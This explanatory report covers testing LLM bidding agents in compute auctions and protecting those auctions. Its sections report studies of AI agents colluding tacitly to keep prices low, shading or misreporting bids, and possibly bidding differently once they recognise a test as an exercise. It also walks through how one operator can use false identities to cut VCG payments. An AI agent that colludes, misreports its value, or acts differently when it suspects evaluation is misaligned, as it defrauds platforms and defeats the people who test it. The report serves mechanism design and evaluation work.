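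In a pay-as-bid auction, the most profitable bid is below the agent's value and depends on the rivals. In *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?*, Khaleti, Tavakoli and colleagues (2026) gave six small reasoning models a value and a menu of five or seven possible bids, each with an estimated chance of winning. The models had to choose the bid with the highest expected profit (the chance of winning times the difference between value and bid). A simple program that calculates this exactly earned 98 percent of the best possible profit on eBay data that the estimates did not use, and random choices earned 71 percent. The models earned 83 to 95 percent when they had to answer after exactly 768 tokens of reasoning. When they chose wrongly, they tended to choose the highest bid on the menu. Five of the models also ran with a limit of 4,096 tokens and earned 96 to 98 percent.

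Errors in a test can make an agent look worse than it is. Khaleti and colleagues initially asked for the answer before the model had closed its reasoning, and the weakest model achieved 42 percent of the improvement that the exact program offered over answering without reasoning. The figure rose to 84 percent when they closed the reasoning first. Albayaydh and Zhao found that their software took the first number in Llama 4 Scout's response as its bid, although the bid came last, so the model at first seemed less truthful than it was.

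Repeating a trial with the same value adds little information, so a tester learns more by trying new values. In one large set of bidding experiments, about 40 percent of the plans that models wrote before bidding exactly duplicated another plan for the same value. Even if the trials were independent, 30 honest bids in 30 trials would not rule out that the agent misreports up to 10 percent of the time.

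Changing the stakes matters because models can react to differences in numbers that should make no difference. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), changing only the units shifted Grok's cooperation rate by up to 63.6 percentage points. The five models in the study often moved in opposite directions. A tester should therefore repeat the auction with values in cents, dollars and thousands of dollars.

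Single-round tests can also miss behaviour that develops over time. *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (2026) simulated households that trade electricity. The selling agents saw past prices and kept pushing the price up, since a buyer who refused had to pay the utility 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. An agent that will see past prices in the real auction should also see them in the test.

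### Sealed bids and rising clocks

In *Engineering Simplicity*, published in September 2026, Kehang Zhu, Anand Shah and David Parkes compared two versions of an auction with three agents. They assigned each agent a value, equally likely to be any whole number of dollars from 0 to 49. The sealed version was a second-price auction. In the clock version, the price rose from zero in steps of 50 cents, and at each step every remaining agent chose whether to stay or leave. The last remaining agent won and paid the price at which the second-to-last dropped out. Agents were not told when their rivals dropped out, so the clock version gave them no more information than the sealed one.

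Honest agents would get the same result from both versions, but the four older models in the main experiment did not:

| Model | Average error, sealed bid | Average error, clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.50 | −$0.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.60 | −$1.20 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.30 | −$0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.30 | −$0.30 |

All four agents bid too low on average in the sealed auction, and some bids were $10 to $20 away from the bidder's value. High and low bids cancel out in these averages. Ignoring direction, Claude's sealed bids were about $2 away from its values on average.

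The clock is easier because it is obviously strategy-proof, a property that Shengwu Li defined in 2017. An auction is obviously strategy-proof if, at every point where a bidder could first depart from the honest strategy, the *worst* result of staying honest is at least as good as the *best* result of departing.

Suppose the shop from the nine o'clock example, which values the slot at $9, takes part in a clock auction. If it leaves when the price is $5, it earns nothing. If it plans to stay until $9, it earns nothing at worst, so staying is safe. Once the price passes $9, leaving still earns nothing, and staying can't earn more. The shop can see this without thinking about its rivals.

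A sealed second-price auction is strategy-proof but not obviously so. An honest bid of $9 earns nothing if a rival bids $10, while a bid of $7 earns $9 if the rivals all bid zero. To see that $9 is still the better bid, the shop has to compare the two bids against each possible set of rival bids.

An ascending auction therefore makes honesty easier to recognize, in addition to being credible in Akbarpour and Li's sense. Its drawback is still that it takes many rounds. If the price rises 50 cents at a time, an agent with a value of $49 may have to answer almost a hundred questions.

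If a platform must use sealed bids, it can try to explain them better. Zhu and colleagues added different texts to the rules and measured the average distance between bid and value, ignoring its direction:

| Text | Error without it | Error with it |
|---|---|---|
| Lays out what happens if the bid is higher or lower than the others | $3.20 | $1.29 |
| Explains that the bid decides whether the agent wins, not what it pays | $3.20 | $1.95 |
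| Asks for the worst case of each possible bid | $3.24 | $3.07 |
| Asks what the other bidders will do | $3.16 | $3.93 |
| Tells the agent to avoid risk | $3.20 | $4.71 |

The first two texts state facts about the auction, and both reduced the error in all four models. The evidence for these effects is moderately strong. Both were statistically significant as planned comparisons, but narrowly missed the usual threshold after a correction for all 20 texts in the study. Asking agents to think about their rivals made bids worse, probably because it led them to work on a problem that bidders in a second-price auction don't have. Operators often give agents general instructions such as "be cautious with money", and the last row suggests that these can make honest agents underbid.

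### What agents write about their bids

Each agent in *Engineering Simplicity* wrote a short plan before it bid. When a plan named a price, the bid almost always matched it, with a correlation of 0.97 to 0.99. The plans also help explain why the older models underbid. The most common plan was to bid just below the value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense only when winners pay their own bids.

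GPT-4o used this plan under all three payment rules. It stated that it intended to bid below its value in 66 percent of its plans for first-price auctions, 68 percent for second-price auctions and 60 percent for third-price auctions, where the winner pays the third-highest bid. With three bidders, the equilibrium bids are two thirds of the value, the full value and twice the value, but GPT-4o bid 82, 88 and 88 percent of its value.

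The agents' plans didn't reliably show whether a change in the rules had improved the bidding. The text explaining that a bid doesn't set the price cut the average error by $1.25, yet none of the 600 plans written under it repeated that point. The text about worst cases raised the share of plans that discussed the worst case from 2 to 43 percent but left the bids about as wrong as before. A platform that judged the two texts by how well agents explained them would have kept the second, less effective one. In the clock auction, Claude 3.5 Haiku bid well whether or not it stated the correct rule for leaving, with an average error of $0.27 when it did and $0.43 when it did not.

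Longer reasoning can also be useful because it contains numbers that software can check. Khaleti and colleagues found that models often calculated the profit from every bid correctly, then chose a bid that was not the best by their own figures. Their audit flagged bids that disagreed with the model's own numbers and replaced them with the exact program's choice. At 768 tokens on the eBay data, this raised the models' share of the available improvement from 42–85 percent to 84–100 percent. An operator can run this check on its own agent, but a platform usually sees only the bid.

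### Newer models and a change of wording

Zhu and colleagues also tested four newer models: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. Under the standard description of the sealed second-price auction, their bids differed from their values by only $0.03 on average, so a clock or a better explanation could hardly improve them. Many of their plans contained a formal argument that honesty is a dominant strategy, including 55 percent of GPT-5's and 43 percent of Claude Sonnet 5's.

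The researchers then described the same auction as a price menu. They told each agent that its "price to win" was the highest bid by any other player, and that it would get the item at this price if it bid more. The payments stayed the same, but the new wording arguably makes it clearer that the agent can't influence the price.

Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose from zero to $8.70, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from $0.12 to $2.24. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini still bid their values. In 145 plans, most of them written for this version, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly derived the equilibrium of a *first-price* auction, in which each of three bidders bids two thirds of their value. Mistakenly applying that rule to the average value of $24.50 would by itself produce an average error of about $8.20.

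An agent that makes this mistake against honest rivals loses about a quarter of its profit. If all three agents make it, the ranking of bids stays the same and the average price falls by a third, from $24.50 to about $16.30. The platform loses money and the operators gain, so the operators have no reason to report the problem.

This is the best reason to repeat a test with different wording. The older models had shown no detectable change under the menu text, and Claude Sonnet 5 had been perfect under the standard one, so neither result predicted this. The wording also affected Claude Sonnet 5 in clock auctions, where the price at which it exited was on average $2.12 from its value under one description and $0.49 under another. A platform should repeat its tests whenever it edits its rules, and an operator should do so whenever it changes models.

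None of these experiments tested the strongest models of late 2026. Those models probably recognize a textbook second-price auction at least as reliably as GPT-5 does, but Claude Sonnet 5's result shows that an agent can be strong at mathematics and still solve the wrong auction.

### How the errors compare with people's

*LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2024, updated September 2026) compared five models with people in seven kinds of auction. Few of the old laboratory studies published individual bids, so the researchers reconstructed plausible human bids from the published averages. They measured each bidder's average distance from the theoretical bid as a percentage of the average theoretical bid. A dash marks cases with fewer than ten usable bids.

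| Auction | People | GPT-5 mini | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price, independent values | 24.8 | 0.1 | 27.6 | 27.1 | 24.1 | 38.2 |
| Second-price, independent values | 5.7 | 0.2 | 8.7 | 3.0 | 9.7 | 54.9 |
| Second-price, related values | 9.3 | 1.4 | 10.7 | 8.0 | 9.6 | 53.1 |
| Clock, exits hidden, related values | 5.8 | – | 0.5 | 1.3 | – | – |
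| Clock, exits visible, related values | 3.5 | – | 0.8 | – | 5.7 | – |
| First-price, shared unknown value | 47.6 | 30.2 | 60.0 | 59.5 | 54.1 | 53.7 |
| Second-price, shared unknown value | 18.2 | 14.8 | 40.6 | 30.9 | 27.2 | 32.3 |

GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini found first-price auctions harder than second-price ones, as people do. They also found clock auctions easier than sealed-bid auctions wherever there was enough data. A designer could therefore use such models as a cheap first check on which of two auctions people would find harder. But the models would be a poor guide to the kind of mistake people would make. About 92 percent of people's dishonest bids in the basic second-price auction were too high, whereas 81 percent of GPT-4o's wrong bids were too low.

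The last two rows matter more for compute. They cover auctions in which the item is worth the same to everyone, but each bidder has only a rough estimate of its value. GPT-5 mini bid almost perfectly when it knew its own value, but made large errors when it had to allow for the winner's curse. An agent that passes a test with assigned values may still overpay for a slot whose value it has to estimate.

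GPT-5 mini also produced no usable bids in the clock auctions. It stated the correct strategy at the start but never completed the step-by-step procedure. Such an agent would do better if the platform let it name its exit price once, which amounts to a sealed bid. Shah and colleagues described a sealed bid to the models in this way, as an automatic exit price on an imaginary clock. The description improved the bids of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku but not those of Gemini, which was already nearly truthful. They found no meaningful learning when they repeated auctions and showed the bidders earlier results.

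### Algorithms that learn to shade their bids

Language models have habits from their training, but a bidding algorithm can learn from the auction itself. In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) built a market in which agents buy a half-finished task, work on it and sell it to the next agent. A language model does the work, and a small neural network sets the bid. The network estimates *v*, the expected resale price or final reward minus the cost of the work, and bids *ξv*, where *ξ* is a fraction between 0 and 1. Bidding less than *v* is called bid shading.

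They compared three payment rules:

| Rule | Buyer pays | Seller receives | Fraction *ξ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | Its own bid | The same amount | Learned |
| Second-price | The second-highest bid | The highest bid, with a subsidy from the platform | Fixed at 1 |
| Credit-conserving Vickrey | The second-highest bid | The same amount | Fixed at 1 |

Under first-price rules, four algorithms learned the fraction *ξ* in different ways. Mirror descent lowers *ξ* after every win and raises it after every loss. Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution for the fraction needed to win and bids a random draw from it. Bayes-optimal bidding uses the same distribution to choose the fraction with the highest expected profit. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, favours choices that earned more than the recent average.

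Competition limited bid shading. When each step in a simulated translation market had only one agent, that agent cut its first-price bid almost to zero. The earlier agents then couldn't recover their costs, and the market collapsed. With two agents per step, mirror descent and PPO kept the market working, but the other two methods did poorly. All four methods succeeded with four agents per step.

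The choice of algorithm also mattered in a market where agents found news and medical documents to answer questions. Agents trained with mirror descent completed 73 percent of tasks, while those trained with PPO completed 40 percent. As rivals' bids rose, a PPO agent that tried a higher bid and still lost earned zero. Because this was less than its past average, it learned to bid lower when it should have bid higher. An operator that saw these low bids might think the agent was deliberately bidding below its true value, when the cause was a fault in its training.

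These experiments show that algorithms learn to shade their bids when shading is profitable. They didn't test whether algorithms learn to bid truthfully when that is more profitable, because Gemp and colleagues imposed truthful bids under both second-price rules. Some of the algorithms would need changes before they could learn to bid truthfully. Mirror descent, for example, lowers its bid after each win, but a lower bid doesn't reduce the price in a second-price auction. The agent would keep lowering its bid until it lost slots that it should have won.

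A tester can't assign values in this market because a task is worth what the next agent will pay for it. In the simulated translation market, the tester can instead compare an agent's estimate of a task's value with the later prices. One agent learned to bid $0.88 under second-price rules for a task that was worth about $0.85, given the average later bids and its own cost. Comparing the estimate with later prices would show whether an agent had shaded its bid or misjudged the value, which a platform can't tell from the bid alone.

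### What assigned values leave out

When a tester tells an agent that a slot is worth $9, the agent doesn't have to work out the value, which may be the hardest part of its job. The coding models in MarketBench misjudged both their token use and their chances of success. Preferences are also hard to estimate. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees each told Claude what they liked to read in a chat of about five minutes, and an agent then traded books for them. The agent's ranking of ten books agreed with the person's own on 61 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mostly because they knew too little about the people they represented. Such an agent could report its estimate truthfully and still bid the wrong value.

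The tests also look more like exercises than real work. The prompt in *Engineering Simplicity* began by telling the agent that it would bid for a prize "in this game", and the newer models often responded with a proof, as if answering an exam question. An agent that recognizes an exercise may give the textbook answer but bid differently for a real processor hour, when the auction rules are part of a long set of instructions and the operator has also asked it to save money. An operator can reduce this problem by putting the assigned value into an ordinary work request, in the agent's usual format.

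A platform can't do this with other firms' agents, but it can randomly vary the wording of its rules in live auctions. Honest agents should bid the same on average under each version. If one version produces lower bids, some agents are responding to the wording. The platform can detect this without knowing any true values, but it can't detect an agent that shades its bids equally under every version.

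Real financial stakes are harder to reproduce in a test. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) found that models' attitudes to risk were inconsistent across financial stakes, and warns that a trial with $1,000 may not predict what an agent will do with someone's retirement savings. Experimenters who run laboratory auctions with people address this by paying participants according to their results. An operator could similarly give its agent a real budget and credit it with a fixed sum for each test slot it wins, so that the slot's value is both real and known. Anthropic's *Project Deal* ran four versions of a market at the same time, one in which people actually exchanged their goods and three only for study. A platform could likewise run a live auction alongside simulated copies to check whether agents bid the same way in both.

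Most of these tests also treat each auction separately, so they would miss an agent that distorts its bids only to lower its future reserve prices, as Nedelec and colleagues' strategic bidder does. To catch one, the tester has to run a long series of auctions, update the reserve price from past bids as the live platform would, and measure regret over the whole series.

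## Guarding against collusion and duplicate bidders

Testing one agent at a time can't show whether two agents are working together. Myerson's theorem doesn't cover collusion either, because it shows only that a bidder can't gain by misreporting while the others report honestly. Two bidders who misreport together can both gain. *Beyond Independent Values* (2026) points out that even dominant-strategy honesty covers only bidders who deviate alone.

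Collusion and duplicate bidding may be easier for AI agents than for people. An operator can copy an agent at almost no cost and enter the copies as separate bidders. Competing operators may use the same model or bidding software, and agents that can message each other can agree on their bids in seconds.

### A pact between two agents

In the auction with two agents, values uniform on [0,1] and a reserve of 0.5, suppose the agents' values are 0.8 and 0.7. The first agent wins and pays 0.7. If the second agent withdraws, the price falls to 0.5 and the first agent's profit rises from 0.1 to 0.3. In return, the first agent can give its partner part of the extra 0.2 or withdraw in a later round.

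The reserve limits the revenue lost to collusion. If the agent with the lower value always withdraws, the platform still sells at 0.5 three quarters of the time, so its average revenue falls from 0.417 to 0.375. Without a reserve, it would fall from 0.333 to zero. The loss is larger if ten agents collude, since average revenue then falls from 0.82 to 0.50 with the reserve and to zero without it. Dropping the reserve therefore makes sense for a platform with many similar bidders only if those bidders actually compete.

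A platform that suspects two agents of colluding can raise its reserve price. Colluding agents act like one buyer whose value is the higher of the two, and the most profitable price to charge that buyer is 1/√3, or about 0.58. With this reserve, the platform earns 0.385 if the agents collude and 0.410 if they don't, so it gives up less than 0.01 if its suspicion is wrong.

A pact is easier to sustain in a second-price auction than in a first-price auction. In a second-price auction, the first agent can bid its full 0.8 and still pay 0.5. To win by breaking the pact, its partner would have to bid more than 0.8 and pay 0.8 for a slot worth 0.7 to it. In a first-price auction, the first agent gets the low price only by bidding 0.5, so its partner can bid 0.51, win, and profit by 0.19.

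Colluding agents in a first-price auction therefore need a reason not to cheat, such as the prospect of future rounds. Suppose two agents value every slot at 1, face no reserve price, and take turns winning for almost nothing. If one cheats, both bid 1 from then on and earn nothing. Each agent keeps to the agreement only if it values profit in the next round at least 62 percent as much as profit now. An agent trained on a year of auctions would easily meet this condition. In a second-price auction, even an agent that cares only about the current round has no reason to cheat.

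In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) reach the same ranking for agents that take turns and see only who won. If the agents instead submit equal low bids and can see each other's bids, collusion is slightly easier to sustain in a first-price auction.

Auctions that exploit correlated values are more exposed to collusion. *Beyond Independent Values* studies an auction that uses rivals' reports to estimate what the winner would pay. If the rivals all underreport, the platform lowers its estimate and the winner pays less. The paper proposes a cap on how far rivals' reports can move the estimate. A tighter cap protects the platform better but gives up some of the extra revenue from correlation.

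### Low bids without an agreement

Learning algorithms can keep prices low without any agreement to do so. Banchio and Skrzypacz simulated two bidders that both valued an item at 1 and chose from 19 bids between 0.05 and 0.95. Each used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the long-run profit from each bid, usually picks the bid with the highest estimate, and sometimes tries another at random. The algorithms couldn't communicate and kept no record of past auctions apart from these estimates.

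In 1,000 runs of a million auctions each, average revenue ended at 0.95 in second-price auctions, the most the permitted bids allowed, and at 0.24 in first-price auctions.

Suppose two algorithms each bid 0.20 in a first-price auction. Each wins half the time and earns 0.40 on average. One of them tries 0.25, always wins and earns 0.75. The other starts losing, tries other bids and eventually also bids 0.25. Both now earn 0.375, which is less than the average they recorded at 0.20, so they tend to lower their bids again. This doesn't happen in a second-price auction, because a winner saves nothing by lowering its own bid.

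The low bids persisted over 100 million auctions when the algorithms never stopped experimenting. Adding a third bidder raised the price but didn't restore full competition. Telling bidders the lowest bid that would have won after each auction did restore it. An algorithm with this information can update its estimate for every bid at once, and it learns that 0.20 would now earn nothing.

Researchers disagree about how far this result generalizes. Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner (2023), in *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions*, reproduced the low bids but found that they could disappear under different Q-learning settings. When they paired Q-learning with other popular algorithms, bids converged to the competitive level. They also showed that agents that maximize profit per dollar spent instead of total profit, as many advertising agents do, pay less on average in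 first-price auctions even when they compete fully. Low revenue alone therefore can't prove collusion, though the published version of the paper adds that this finding doesn't make collusion unlikely in real markets.

*Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) also found that auction format had little effect on Q-learning bidders. The number of bidders mattered far more. With other algorithms, which format earned more depended on how the agents learned.

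"Collusion" may not be the right word for Banchio and Skrzypacz's result. A cartel normally survives because its members expect punishment if they cheat, but these algorithms can't remember who cheated. *Institutional AI* (2026) notes that Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin argue that some such patterns reflect imperfect exploration. That explanation fits the simulations better, since more information about the bids made the problem go away. The platform still loses three quarters of its revenue, but it can respond by improving feedback instead of looking for conspirators.

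A platform can try to distinguish collusion from market power by experiment. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) tested whether simulated agents punished a rival that deviated from the shared strategy, and whether prices changed when the agents ignored future profit. Two low-demand markets showed signs of tacit collusion. Prices were also high in another market, but the agents there didn't retaliate, and the paper attributes those prices to the sellers' market power.

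### Language models and shared software

Language models already have general knowledge of bargaining, so they may not need thousands of rounds to learn to bid low. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had pairs of GPT-4 agents bid in repeated first-price auctions. Both agents valued the item at *v*, and they couldn't communicate. Each saw its results from the last 100 auctions and notes it had written for itself. The experiment had 24 runs of 300 auctions each, 12 with each of two prompts. Both prompts told the agent to maximize long-run profit, but one added that lower bids mean lower payments, and the other that higher bids win more often.

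Agents with the first prompt earned an average of 0.115*v* per auction, so the platform received 77 percent of the item's value. With the second prompt they earned 0.006*v*, and the platform received almost all of it. Neither prompt mentioned collusion, and an operator could easily write the first one without meaning any harm. The agents also learned the lowest winning bid after each auction. This information had restored competition between Q-learning algorithms, but it wasn't enough to do so here.

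GPT-4 is now an old model, but Fish and colleagues later used GPT-5.2 to repeat a related experiment in which two agents set prices for competing products. The median price was 1.72, roughly halfway between the competitive price of 1.47 and the monopoly price of 1.92.

Adding bidders seems to reduce collusion. Tolety (2025), in *Tacit Bidder-Side Collusion*, had language models decide when to accept a payout offered by a platform in repeated Dutch auctions. With few bidders, the platform paid more than the competitive price, and the excess disappeared as the number of bidders grew. Blocking communication probably reduces collusion too. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), sellers colluded more when they could send each other messages, though they often earned less overall when they did.

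Mixing different models is a less reliable way to prevent collusion. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that differences in patience weakened collusion on prices, but differences in model size could strengthen it, because the smaller model followed the larger one's price. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) also found that mixing models doesn't reliably prevent collusion.

The best real-market evidence concerns ordinary bidding software. In *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition*, Eschenbaum (2026) studied large batteries that sell electricity in Australia, where rival owners often buy their bidding software from the same provider. When a battery held back capacity, Eschenbaum recalculated the market price as if the battery had offered that capacity at a lower price. In the evening peak, batteries passed up sales that would have raised their owner's profit but lowered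 the profit of rivals with the same software. The bids fitted a model in which the software gave those rivals' profits about as much weight as the owner's.

None of 500 comparison groups of batteries with different software explained the bids as well. The effect cost consumers an estimated $5.5 million a year and appeared only where one provider's software controlled more than about 30 percent of the battery capacity close to the market price.

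More public information made the bids of batteries with the same software more closely correlated. A compute platform therefore faces a trade-off in deciding what to publish. Telling bidders the lowest winning bid can help independent algorithms learn, but it can also help agents with shared software coordinate, or help colluding bidders catch anyone who breaks their agreement.

### One operator posing as several bidders

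An operator can collude without a partner by bidding under invented identities. Suppose a platform sells two slots under VCG prices. A and B each need both slots, which are worth 1.2 to A and 1.0 to B. If A bids honestly, it wins and pays 1.0, the value B loses by not getting the slots, for a profit of 0.2.

Now A enters two agents under different names, and each bids 0.9 for one slot. Together they beat B. Without the first agent, B would win and the total value would be 1.0. With the first agent present, the second agent gets 0.9, so the first agent pays the difference of 0.1. The second agent pays 0.1 for the same reason. A gets both slots for 0.2, and its profit rises to 1.0.

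| | A bids as one | A bids as two |
|---|---|---|
| Bids from A | 1.2 for both slots | 0.9 for each slot |
| A pays | 1.0 | 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 |
| A's profit | 0.2 | 1.0 |

Each of A's agents makes B's loss look mostly like the other agent's doing, so nobody pays for most of it.

The trick can backfire. If B's value were 1.7, A's two agents would still win but would pay 0.8 each, or 1.6 in total, for slots worth 1.2. A could avoid this by having each agent bid 0.6, which would still cut its payment from 1.0 to 0.8 in the original example. But if a third operator bid 0.7 for a single slot, that operator and one of A's agents would win, and A would pay 0.6 for a slot it can't use alone.

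The fraud works because B needs both slots or neither, as might happen with a training job that needs a fixed number of GPUs. *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities* proves that false names never help if each additional slot is worth less to the rivals as a group. If B instead valued its first slot at 0.6 and its second at 0.4, A would pay 1.0 for both slots under one name. If A posed as two bidders who each bid 0.9, it would pay 0.6 per slot, or 1.2 in total.

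In a second-price auction for a single slot, a bidder gains nothing in that round by using extra identities. Suppose A values the slot at 0.8 and bids that amount. Adding a second bid of 0.7 either changes nothing or raises the price A pays. Adding one above 0.8 could win A additional auctions only at prices above what the slot is worth to A. According to *Towards Decentralized Searcher Competition in MEV Markets* (2026), Pan and colleagues proved that the second-price auction is the only rule that prevents gains from extra identities for every set of bids while also making honesty a dominant strategy, treating bidders alike and always selling.

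Over many rounds, an operator can still benefit from extra identities. If the platform sets each agent's reserve price from the other agents' past bids, the operator can use a second agent to submit low bids and bring down the first one's reserve.

When bidders want bundles, preventing them from exploiting an auction with false names can greatly reduce the total value it achieves. *VCG Under False-name Attacks* (2019) cites a result that, under reasonable conditions, any such auction of *m* items achieves at most 2/(*m* + 1) of the best total value in the worst case. For 20 slots, that is less than 10 percent.

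### Withholding the slot when the runner-up is high

*Reversing Reserve Logic* (Odahara, 2026) proposes a rule for allocating scarce goods, such as accelerator time, when the platform can't tell which accounts belong to the same bidder. The platform wants to serve its intended users, such as small research teams, and keep out a commercial bidder that can open any number of accounts. Each account submits a deposit instead of a bid, and the largest deposit normally wins.

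Suppose there are two intended users. The slot is worth 1.5 to each, but each can deposit only a limited amount, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A reseller values the slot at 0.95 and can deposit any amount up to 1. If the largest deposit is 1, Odahara's formula gives this rule:

| Second-largest deposit | Slot | Largest deposit |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.54 | Goes to the leader | Refunded |
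| 0.54 to 0.86 | Goes to the leader | Kept by the platform |
| Above 0.86 | Stays idle | Kept by the platform |

A high runner-up deposit is evidence that the leader is the reseller, because the reseller competes with two intended users, while an intended user competes with only one. The chance that at least one competing deposit is above 0.86 is 26 percent for the reseller and 14 percent for an intended user. On average the reseller would win slots worth 0.70 and lose 0.70 in deposits, so it has no reason to enter. An intended user who can deposit 1 still expects to gain about 0.84.

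Odahara's rule leaves a slot idle when the second-highest deposit is too high, whereas Myerson's reserve does so when the highest bid is too low. Under Odahara's rule, deposits the platform keeps also count as a loss to users. In this example, the rule withholds the slot in 2.9 percent of auctions but raises the intended users' total gain by 4.7 percent over the best rule that always serves the leader, because it can refund deposits more often. If the reseller's value were below 0.75, the best rule would never withhold the slot. If that value were above 1, no rule in the class Odahara studies could keep the reseller out without sometimes withholding the slot.

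Extra accounts don't help the reseller, since a second large deposit only makes its own runner-up look suspicious. But Odahara proves this only for one such bidder facing users who each deposit as much as they can, and says the rule doesn't prevent manipulation through false names in general. The reseller is also indifferent between entering and staying out, unless it has to pay to create an account.

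The rule is a poor fit for the nine o'clock auction because it assumes that the slot is worth the same to every intended user, and so treats the shop and the photo sorter alike. It can also be harsh on honest losers. A user that deposits 0.5 when a rival deposits 0.9 gets no slot and loses the 0.5. A platform that can identify its bidders has better options.

### Identity checks, deposits and limits

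An identity check deals with the VCG fraud directly. If the platform knows that A owns both agents, it can calculate a single payment for A. Without A, B would gain 1.0, so A pays 1.0 however many agents it enters.

Open agent markets can't easily tell when one operator controls several bidders. *AgentValve* describes protocols that let agents register without anyone's permission, and *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) says that no current standard guarantees that two agents belong to different operators. Methods that verify unique people don't work for software that anyone can copy. *Toward Web 4.0* suggests model fingerprints, statements from operators, or collateral. A fingerprint would show that two agents run the same model, but many unrelated operators use the same model. A compute platform has an advantage because somebody has to pay the bill, so it can require a contract and a verified payment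 account. An operator may still bid through subsidiaries or resellers.

Limits per operator depend on the same check. In a free lottery for the nine o'clock hour, the photo sorter's operator could enter eight copies and raise its chance of winning from 33 to 80 percent. The winning job's average value would fall from $5.33 to $2.30. A limit of one entry per verified operator would prevent this, but a limit of one per account wouldn't.

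An ordinary refundable deposit does little to deter bidding under false names. In the VCG example, A's agents win, pay what they owe and get their deposits back. A fee for each extra account would deter A only if it exceeded the 0.8 that A gains by splitting its bid, and a fee that large would drive away small honest bidders. Odahara's deposits deter the reseller because the platform sometimes keeps them.

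None of these checks stops separate operators from colluding, or their agents from learning to bid low. The platform's main protections against both are a reserve price and enough independent competitors. It should count competitors by bidding software as well as by operator, because ten operators whose agents all take their bids from one provider may compete no harder than a single firm. The 30 percent threshold comes from one electricity market and may not apply to compute.
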